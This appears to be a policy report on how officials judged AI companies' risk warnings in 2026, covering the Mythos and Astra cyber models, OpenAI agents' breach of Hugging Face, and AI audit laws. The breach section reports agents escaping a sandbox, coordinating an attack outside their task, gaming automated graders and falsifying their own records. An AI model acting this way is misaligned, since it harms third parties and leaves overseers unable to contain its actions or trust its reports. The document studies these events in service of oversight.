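| May | Bank of England, FCA and British Treasury | Joint statement to financial firms | None |
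| 7 July | ECB's supervisory chair | Asked banks for action plans | Public cybersecurity agencies |
| 9 July | Bank of England governor | Letter to parliamentary committee | UK AI Security Institute, and Anthropic for one figure |

The American meeting came before the Institute published its results, and the Canadian one probably did too. The faster responses were also less formal. American Banker noted that the ECB was setting concrete expectations while American financial regulators had set none, although US officials had reacted first.

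The table does not show that officials trusted the Institute more than Anthropic. They could not have cited the Institute's results before it published them, and by July they also had other models to consider. Regulators may avoid naming a company simply because their rules have to apply to every company's products.

### The sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, objected within two days in a post on 9 April that gave three reasons to think the announcement was overblown (AIFans, *Gary Marcus*). In May he wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after the American evaluator METR estimated that Mythos could complete software tasks that take a human at least 16 hours. Clawdbytes (2026) summarises the May post as an attempt to calm people who took METR's graph as a sign of doom.

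In May, Marcus objected to how people read a graph from METR, an outside evaluator, and he had a point. The graph covers software tasks, and METR itself considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But his objection doesn't apply to the flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed, or to the British test.

Marcus's doubts deserve more attention because he does not dismiss every advance in AI. On 11 April, between two sceptical posts about Mythos, he published one calling Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, the biggest advance since the language model.

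The Record reported that Bruce Schneier and other security researchers also thought early claims might overstate the immediate threat, since similar warnings had accompanied earlier AI tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence and noted another argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks but its release had not led to a catastrophe. This weakens any claim that Mythos was uniquely dangerous. It is less useful for judging whether the danger is real, because defenders had some weeks' warning and criminals may take longer than that to adopt new tools.

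The Institute tested a newer version of Mythos in May. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six could easily be due to chance. But the new version also finished Cooling Tower, the simulation that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### September: Astra and the calls to slow down

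OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. The company began a limited release two days later. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

As with Mythos, a government test became public only after the developer's announcement, this time almost four weeks later. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI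 model.

Meanwhile the developers had moved from warning about particular models to warning about the pace of the whole field. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

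Trump answered within two days that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026). Trump said that weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

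These remarks concern what the government should do, not how likely Trump thinks a catastrophe is. His administration also took some steps that suggest it gave the warnings at least some weight. It agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

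Washington responded to Anthropic's warning in April but rejected its proposal in September, although the source was the same. In April, officials could help by telling banks to fix their software, which the banks should have been doing anyway. In September, Amodei wanted AI companies to advance more slowly, whereas Trump wants the US industry to lead the world. The April warning concerned one model and specific flaws, while the September warning depended on a forecast of where AI is heading. Between the two warnings, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave officials evidence that did not depend on a chief executive's word.

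The British responses cannot isolate the effect of the source either. Bailey named Anthropic on 14 April and the ministers named the Institute on 15 April, but they were speaking to different audiences about different findings.

### Candour, advertising or a bid for rules

Some officials and commentators think a developer that issues warnings may be speaking candidly, advertising, or seeking rules that would burden its rivals more than itself.

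The argument that Anthropic was being candid rests mainly on what it gave up. It kept its best model off the open market and offered free use worth up to $100 million, although that figure is the price of the service, not Anthropic's cost of providing it. The announcement was also not entirely Anthropic's idea. SecurityWeek reports that details of the model had leaked less than two weeks earlier, in a set of almost 3,000 files that the company had failed to secure. The leak had already revealed that the model existed, although Anthropic still chose how to describe the danger.

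Some of the lost sales may also not have been Anthropic's choice. Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to the delay with officials, and the law firm CMS reports that access stayed at around 40 organisations after the White House asked Anthropic not to distribute the model more widely. If the government asked for the restriction, the lost sales are weaker evidence of what the company believed.

Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, and suggested that some people wanted to keep AI in a few hands. He also granted that some safety concerns would be legitimate. As a competitor, he had an obvious motive to make the accusation. His company expanded a restricted-access programme for cybersecurity within days of the Mythos announcement, and in September it limited Astra's cyber abilities in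 much the same way.

The warning helped sell the product. Banks wanted to use Mythos after hearing how dangerous it was, and Bailey complained that British banks couldn't. Once their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. On 6 October Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals, in three tiers of access. A sincerely worried company could have done all of this, because a tool that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders.

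The Institute found that the model was not ordinary, which is evidence against the claim that Anthropic invented the danger, though its warning could be both accurate and advertising. Marketing could still explain claims that nobody outside the company has confirmed, such as the total number of flaws. Bailey's figure of 23,019 refers to "candidate" flaws, some of which may turn out to be harmless or mistaken.

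David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, favoured the third explanation well before Mythos existed. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought was hurting start-ups. Small (2026) lists Sacks among the critics who made the same charge about Mythos in April.

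Rules that apply equally to everyone can still favour large companies. A $10 million audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, and 20% for a start-up with $50 million. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the related worry that the response to Mythos could concentrate control of AI.

But the rules and requests that followed Mythos in Britain and the euro area applied to banks and other businesses, not to rival developers. In its announcement, Anthropic proposed an independent body to run large cybersecurity projects and did not ask for licences or limits on competitors. The charge fits the September proposals better. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, and Amodei wanted companies to coordinate their pace, which could protect the current leaders from being overtaken. Both companies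 also promised to accept outside evaluators, which is riskier for a company with something to hide.

Sacks later accused Anthropic of the opposite fault. According to Coinlive, another cryptocurrency news site, he said that Anthropic had called a flaw in its newer model Fable "not serious", and that the government and outside testers disagreed. His two complaints could both be true, since a company might exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and play down a defect that could force it to withdraw a product. An official who believes this should adjust Anthropic's estimates of general AI risk downwards and its estimates of the risk from such defects upwards.

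The evidence suggests that the warning about Mythos was broadly accurate about the model's abilities and also good for business. Once the Institute had confirmed those abilities, Anthropic's motives hardly mattered in judging that part of the claim. They matter more in judging the call for a slower pace, because no test can show whether Amodei is right about the future.

### Employees and former employees

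An official who distrusts a company's statements can turn to people who work there or used to. On 17 September 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". The witnesses were former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, and former employees of Google and Meta.

Saunders testified that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI's engineers, including him, could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. He also thought AI as capable as humans at most valuable work might arrive in as little as three years. The senators had good reason to treat these statements differently. Saunders knew about the security gap from his job, few outsiders could have known of it, and investigators could check it. His forecast was one expert's opinion, and working at OpenAI did not give him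 a track record as a forecaster.

Current employees have more recent information than former ones, but they depend on the company for their salary and may have promised to keep its secrets. Former employees can speak more freely, although their knowledge goes out of date quickly when companies release new models every few months. Some also have a grievance or a new employer with interests of its own.

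Leaving an AI company doesn't always end an employee's financial tie to it. Vox reported in May 2024 that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms. A warning that costs the speaker money is more clearly against the speaker's interest than a warning from a chief executive. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

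A warning that requires personal sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Officials also hear mostly from the insiders who are most alarmed. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers think a catastrophe is likely, and half of those 20 resign and speak out while everyone else stays silent. A committee would hear ten consistent and sincere warnings from a company in which 98% of the researchers disagree. The committee would learn more about what insiders believe from an anonymous survey of all the researchers, which would also protect those who can't afford to resign.

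Local politicians have also begun to consult insiders. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from AI companies and from people who had recently left them, according to the Texas broadcaster KSAT. Such a hearing lets officials ask a company and its former staff the same question. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a safety test took place, the officials can ask for the records.

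## The Hugging Face breach: a company's account beside outside investigations

In August and September 2026, members of Congress asked OpenAI for records of this kind. That July, the company had been testing AI agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and hundreds of the agents worked together to break into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. Legislators could learn about the breach from OpenAI, from Hugging Face, from investigators OpenAI had let in, and from researchers who had not asked for permission. The legislators' letters show which of these accounts they used.

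### Two reports on one day

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had asked for, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees did the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was working for METR on contract. Greenblatt (2026) posted a summary of the investigation under the same title on Redwood's website on 27 August, so an official who cites METR and Redwood as two sources is counting one investigation twice.

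| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | OpenAI | OpenAI, which paid no fee but gave free use of its models worth about $400,000 |
| What the investigators could see | The company's own systems and staff, with the security firm CrowdStrike among its advisers | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers, during six days at OpenAI |
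| Period | From 8 May | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the material from 7 July onwards |
| Who controlled the text | OpenAI | METR, but OpenAI could remove anything not already public |
| Main judgment | The attack was an unintended by-product of agents trying to pass a test | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway |

Neither report gives a probability that something similar will happen again, so an official has to work that out for herself.

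The two reports were published separately, but they are also not fully independent of each other. OpenAI supplied METR's data and used METR's results in its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance and did not try to confirm its contents.

METR could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. It also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. To check whether OpenAI had provided all the relevant records, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the records for the agents that wrote them. It concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. This check is useful, but OpenAI supplied the messages as well as the records.

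Three people could not read nearly all the material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any.

OpenAI's control over the text mattered less than it might have, since METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report says so. One marked gap is about how the research model was trained and used, which would help an official judge whether models on sale might behave the same way. METR also admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected how it drafted and edited the report. It stands by its conclusions, but a reader might reasonably expect the wording to favor OpenAI slightly.

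Barrios and colleagues' participants distrusted papers that a company could review. A company with that power has no reason to remove findings that suit it, so a reader should heavily discount METR's findings that favour the company. Unfavourable findings that remain after the company's review deserve a much smaller discount. A reader can infer very little from the absence of findings on a subject.

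### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and METR agree on which models took part, and both say that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face, the victim, supported OpenAI's claim that the agents were not trying to do damage. Its employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Victims rarely have a reason to excuse an attacker, so this is better evidence than OpenAI's own word. However, the two companies were by then working together on the response, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July.

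According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated marking worked so they could pass tasks that were impossible to do properly. This difference in motive matters for risk estimates because an agent that steals answers spoils one test, whereas agents that learn to deceive whatever checks their work could make many tests unreliable, including those governments use.

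METR also found falsified entries in about 7% of the agents' records. All the cases it noticed were small trials and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's management came from OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI describes three occasions on which its staff or monitoring systems noticed something wrong before the attack:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
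- On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the company's software to communicate. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over part of the system. OpenAI took that part offline and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the breach began.

METR could not have judged how well OpenAI handled these warnings, because its agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI did ask METR to consider whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour, and METR concluded that it had. The test's authors estimated that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be broken into in the required way, and agents given impossible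 tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's conclusion is well supported, but it also shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's agents to the test.

OpenAI offered the reassurance that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. METR did not test this claim, but thought one of those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Other researchers, working without OpenAI's help, found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to a letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat (Blumenthal, 2026). Neither investigation had covered these posts. The researchers also suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. OpenAI had no chance to edit their work, but they couldn't check their findings against the company's records because they had no access to them.

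### Which accounts officials cited

In the first weeks, officials had only company statements and press reports. On 31 July, two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*). Their letter, published by the committee's Democrats (2026), started from what OpenAI had "revealed".

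In a letter dated 4 August, state attorneys general cited Hugging Face's interim report for a count of more than 17,000 actions in the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also cited a Reuters article whose sources said OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week. OpenAI's later technical report is consistent with the Reuters account. It dates the agents' presence in Hugging Face's systems from 11 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July.

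Six days later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other House members sent 23 questions and asked for the raw logs of what the agents did. Their letter (Office of Representative Casar, 2026) also mentioned two unauthorised actions that OpenAI's agents had taken in tests at the UK AI Security Institute. It cited a page published by OpenAI for outside testers' findings.

After 26 August, legislators could compare OpenAI's account with METR's. Casar wrote again on 2 September and Blumenthal on 9 September. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in a letter also dated 9 September.

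| Date in 2026 | Officials | Company accounts they cited | Outside accounts they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez | OpenAI | Press reports |
| 4 August | State attorneys general | Hugging Face | Reuters, Tom's Hardware |
| 10 August | Casar and 28 others | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Politico, Reuters, Axios, UK AI Security Institute |
| 2 September | Casar | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
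| 9 September | Blumenthal | OpenAI | METR, *New York Times*, *Time*, independent researchers |
| 9 September | Hawley | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, Anthropic researchers |

The September letters used the sources for different purposes. Casar (2026) took the size of the operation from METR, which counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and some 700 taking part in the attack. He took the dates of the missed warnings from OpenAI's disclosures. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley opened his inquiry in response to OpenAI's own findings and called it "reckless" that the company had not done more once its staff knew about the agents. He accepted what OpenAI admitted but complained that it had "redacted many important details".

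The admissions were against OpenAI's interest, so legislators could believe them without an outside check, but had less reason to believe the account was complete.

They also judged METR's findings separately from the terms of its work. Casar used METR's figures in the same letter that dismissed "hand-picked investigators" with six days of access. Hawley wrote that the investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, said that OpenAI had allowed only a week of data. The agreed period was 18 days, but almost everything METR reviewed came from the last seven, so his description was fair in substance. All three directed their criticism at OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, later testified before Hawley's subcommittee.

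OpenAI also cited the outside report, according to Casar, who said the company's reply to his first letter referred him to METR and Redwood's work, among other publications. The report did not cover his questions about earlier incidents or OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave both out. When Hawley and another senator wrote in September, a company spokesman pointed to OpenAI's own "detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

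The letters from Casar and Blumenthal to some extent dropped METR's qualifications. Casar wrote that agents had tried to alter their records "to avoid detection", and Blumenthal wrote that they had coordinated to avoid being caught. But in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with their records was to fool the automated marking, and never to fool people. Someone who read only the letters could easily conclude that METR had found agents hiding their actions from their supervisors, which is a more serious danger than cheating a marking program.

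### What late disclosure did to OpenAI's credibility

OpenAI moved quickly once it had connected its agents to the break-in. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

It was much slower to disclose the earlier incidents. The public first heard at a security conference in early August that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The full sequence of missed warnings became public on 26 August, three months after staff first saw agents on the internet without permission.

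Casar told the company that the incident was "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested". Blumenthal opened his letter with a similar complaint and quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while". Both asked for information that would let them rely less on the company's word. Blumenthal wanted a list of every incident in which agents had escaped, and Casar wanted the logs.

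A delay can mean that a company was hiding a problem or that it did not know about it. OpenAI gives the second explanation, saying that its incident-response leaders had not understood what the messages between agents meant. If so, the problem is closer to random error than to bias in the formula for weight. The company's statements would be sincere but often wrong, because its managers did not know what its systems were doing. Either explanation justifies giving its next assurance less weight, but better monitoring would fix only ignorance, and outsiders would need access to the company's records to address concealment.

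The letters are only suggestive evidence of lost trust. Nobody measured whether these legislators' opinions of OpenAI changed. Casar was already demanding the logs on 10 August, before the company had published the full sequence of warnings. He and Blumenthal also had bills to promote, which gave them reason to describe the company as untrustworthy whatever they privately believed. Casar was to sponsor a House bill banning "superintelligent" AI, and Blumenthal's letter argued for his own bill on mandatory audits.

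Disclosing problems promptly did not win OpenAI much credit either. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Six days later, Blumenthal used this against the company, asking why it had released such a model. His question was reasonable, but a developer watching the exchange might decide to admit less next time. METR worried that its own report would have the same effect.

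### Whether an event replaces an estimate

After July, officials knew from the Hugging Face breach, and not only from forecasts, that AI agents could escape a test and attack another company. The breach also moved focus groups more than executives' warnings did. But to judge how likely a repeat is, officials need to know how often such incidents happen, and they still depend on the companies for that information.

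Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance that agents escape about twice a year and a 90% chance that they escape about once in 20 years. If she learns of one escape in a year, the probability of the higher rate rises to 39%. If she learns of two, it rises to 96%. Whether the company tells her about the second escape therefore matters more than further details about the first. The calculation assumes that the escapes are unrelated. Several of the incidents at OpenAI involved the same piece of software, so they should be treated as weaker evidence than separate failures would be. Even so, the calculation shows why Casar and Blumenthal were right to ask for a full list.

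Officials used the breach to support different policies. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, cited it when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information they could use to assess its models. A Senate letter on access to AI models, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), cited the breach to argue for almost the opposite of tighter control. During the attack, Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused to help. The letter warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if American ones became unreliable.

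Hawley used an estimate of AI risk to justify an inquiry without adopting it himself. His September letter cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. At his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

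He proposed instead to make companies pay for harm done by agents they had designed recklessly. This policy relies less on forecasts than a ban or a pause, because the company has to estimate the risk beforehand and a court decides after the harm has happened. Companies also know more about their models than legislators do. But a company cannot pay damages greater than its own value, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Legislators would still have to act on somebody's estimate to prevent those. A court would also need evidence of what the agents did, and in this case OpenAI held nearly all of it.

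At the same hearing, Painter asked the government and the companies to publish more about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators agreed (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The senators did not agree on what to do next.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. From 3 January 2027, they will control the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony. A Democratic committee chair could then subpoena the logs that OpenAI did not give Casar. But the new committees will have to weigh the breach against other possible investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that lawmakers say they plan, and its entries from 24 November to 1 December concern Nvidia,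 Google and contractors to the Department of Homeland Security.

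## Auditors: the laws that rely on them and the doubts about their independence

A subpoena helps Congress only after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers hope audits will produce evidence earlier, and several laws and agreements now give outsiders' findings some formal standing. But under most of them, the developer decides whether to hire an auditor, chooses which one, pays for the audit and receives the report.

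### Why lawmakers want outside checks

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out much of the reasoning. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned it after vetoing a stricter AI safety bill in 2024. The report draws lessons from industries, including energy, in which companies knew more than the public about the harm their products did. Oil companies' scientists projected global warming accurately, while the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that 63% to 83% of the projections Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate.

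In the oil company example, policymakers already had independent estimates, because academic and government scientists were making similar projections at the time. They did not know that the company's own researchers agreed. That agreement would have been much harder to dismiss than another warning from a university, because it went against the company's interests. An AI auditor may likewise be most useful for finding out what a developer's own staff already believe. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw agents on the internet without permission three months before the public got the full story.

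*Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies can't solve the problem by publishing more, because some details about a model have to stay secret and others mean little to non-experts. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion, as accountants do with company finances. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or want to audit them, so they could gain from the laws they recommend.

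In a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey, roughly three quarters of Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, argued that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework".

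### What each instrument requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is no riskier than a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Act itself allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to examine a model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

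California's SB 53 (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but a developer that uses none can say so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on similar disclosures and does not require an outside audit.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluation, which overlooks the Illinois law.

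Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models itself and require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. The bill has not passed and will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. A second bill, the Frontier Act, would also write testing requirements into federal law. It has some support in both parties, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote on it in September.

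| Instrument and status | Who chooses and pays the assessor | What the assessor can see | Who receives the findings | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, in use) | The developer | What the developer provides | The EU's AI Office | The Commission can demand fixes, restrict the model or impose fines under the AI Act |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer, if it uses one | What the developer provides | The public, as far as the developer's own reports describe them | No set consequence |
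| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed, starting in stages) | The company, if it uses one | What the company provides | The company | The auditor lists fixes, and the audit may matter in a lawsuit |
| California's November 2026 proposals (not law) | The developer pays, and the state might choose | "Sufficient" access during training, development and use | State regulators, without redactions | The state could order a shutdown in an emergency |
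| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (not passed) | The Department of Energy does the testing | Code, training data and weights on request | The department and the developer | No automatic ban, but fines of at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part |

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of the laws because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and NPR reports that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check whether the companies keep that promise. An official who hears that a company has met its commitments under the Accord would need to ask who examined the company and what they saw.

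### California's two auditor laws

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state credential for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, whom it calls independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A group that only tests what a model can do may therefore fall outside the registry.

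Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a credentialed auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out the most blatant conflict of interest, but a company that dislikes this year's report can still hire a different auditor next year.

The findings also don't have to reach the government. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company. The report must cover the audit's results, its limitations and any fixes needed, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Credentialed auditors must also report to the state and its legislature each year, but those reports cover their methods, governance and funding.

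Audits have their clearest formal standing in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Someone suing over harm from the model would have had to disprove this. Lawmakers dropped the presumption, and under the final law the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so a jury can decide how much weight the audit deserves. Because the wording refers to the fact that an audit took place rather than to its result, a company might cite a critical audit as a sign of care, while the person suing could cite the same report as proof that the company knew about the problem.

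Lawmakers also loosened the rules on auditors changing jobs. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor hoping for a well-paid job at an AI company next year may therefore still have reason to be lenient. The law is stricter about moves from companies to audit firms, which can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the company in the previous 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended a waiting period in both directions.

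On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the registry and the credential forward to 2027. The credential remains voluntary, but California requires audits for a more familiar harm. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* notes that SB 1119, signed a day after the auditor laws, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots.

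### The November proposals

Under the same order, a group of experts considered how the state could strengthen its safety laws. Its four members were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Three had worked for or advised the federal government on technology. Newsom released the group's recommendations in Washington on 18 November.

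The proposals would remove much of the developer's control over the audit. The state would set minimum standards, license auditors and withdraw the licences of those lacking independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group also asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself. The proposals would also cut the deadline for developers to report critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and would allow the state to limit the use of AI to design new AI.

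The strongest proposal would let officials order a dangerous model shut down immediately if its developer can't or won't contain it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. The developer could then challenge the order in court.

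This standard might demand far more certainty than a comparison of costs would. A shutdown, like the $1 billion policy in the earlier example, could be worth its cost if the chance of disaster were 0.1%, but few judges would call evidence for a 0.1% chance compelling. An auditor's formal finding could help an official meet the standard, while a forecaster's estimate probably could not. So two sources that deserve equal weight as evidence could affect the state's actions very differently.

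None of this was law at the start of December. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Newsom had draft legislation ready and wanted it passed before he leaves office. Lawmakers were due back on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has also promised to move quickly.

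### Whether audits earn the credibility they confer

No published experiment appears to have shown officials the same AI safety claim with and without an audit. Some evidence comes from lenders, who have money at stake. Minnis (2011), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, compared private American firms with and without audited accounts. Audited firms paid lower interest rates, and lenders gave audited accounts more weight when they set the rate. They had good reason to, because audited accounts also predicted a firm's later cash flows better. Firms chose whether to buy an audit, so part of the difference may reflect the kind of firm that buys one.

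Audits can also be credible without being accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to submit pollution audits to the regulator. These audits had formal standing, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the true share at 59%.

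An official who relies on an AI audit may never find out whether it was right, unless there is a disaster, so she could go on trusting a poor auditor for years. By contrast, a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays, and a pollution inspector can measure the smoke again.

Suppose, for example, that one in ten new models is unsafe. A strict auditor passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, while a lenient auditor passes 99% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones. A pass from the strict auditor lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 2.3%, but a pass from the lenient auditor lowers it only to 8.2%. An official who can't tell the two apart, and assumes that every registered auditor is strict, will put the chance that a model passed by the lenient auditor is unsafe at 2.3%, less than a third of the true figure.

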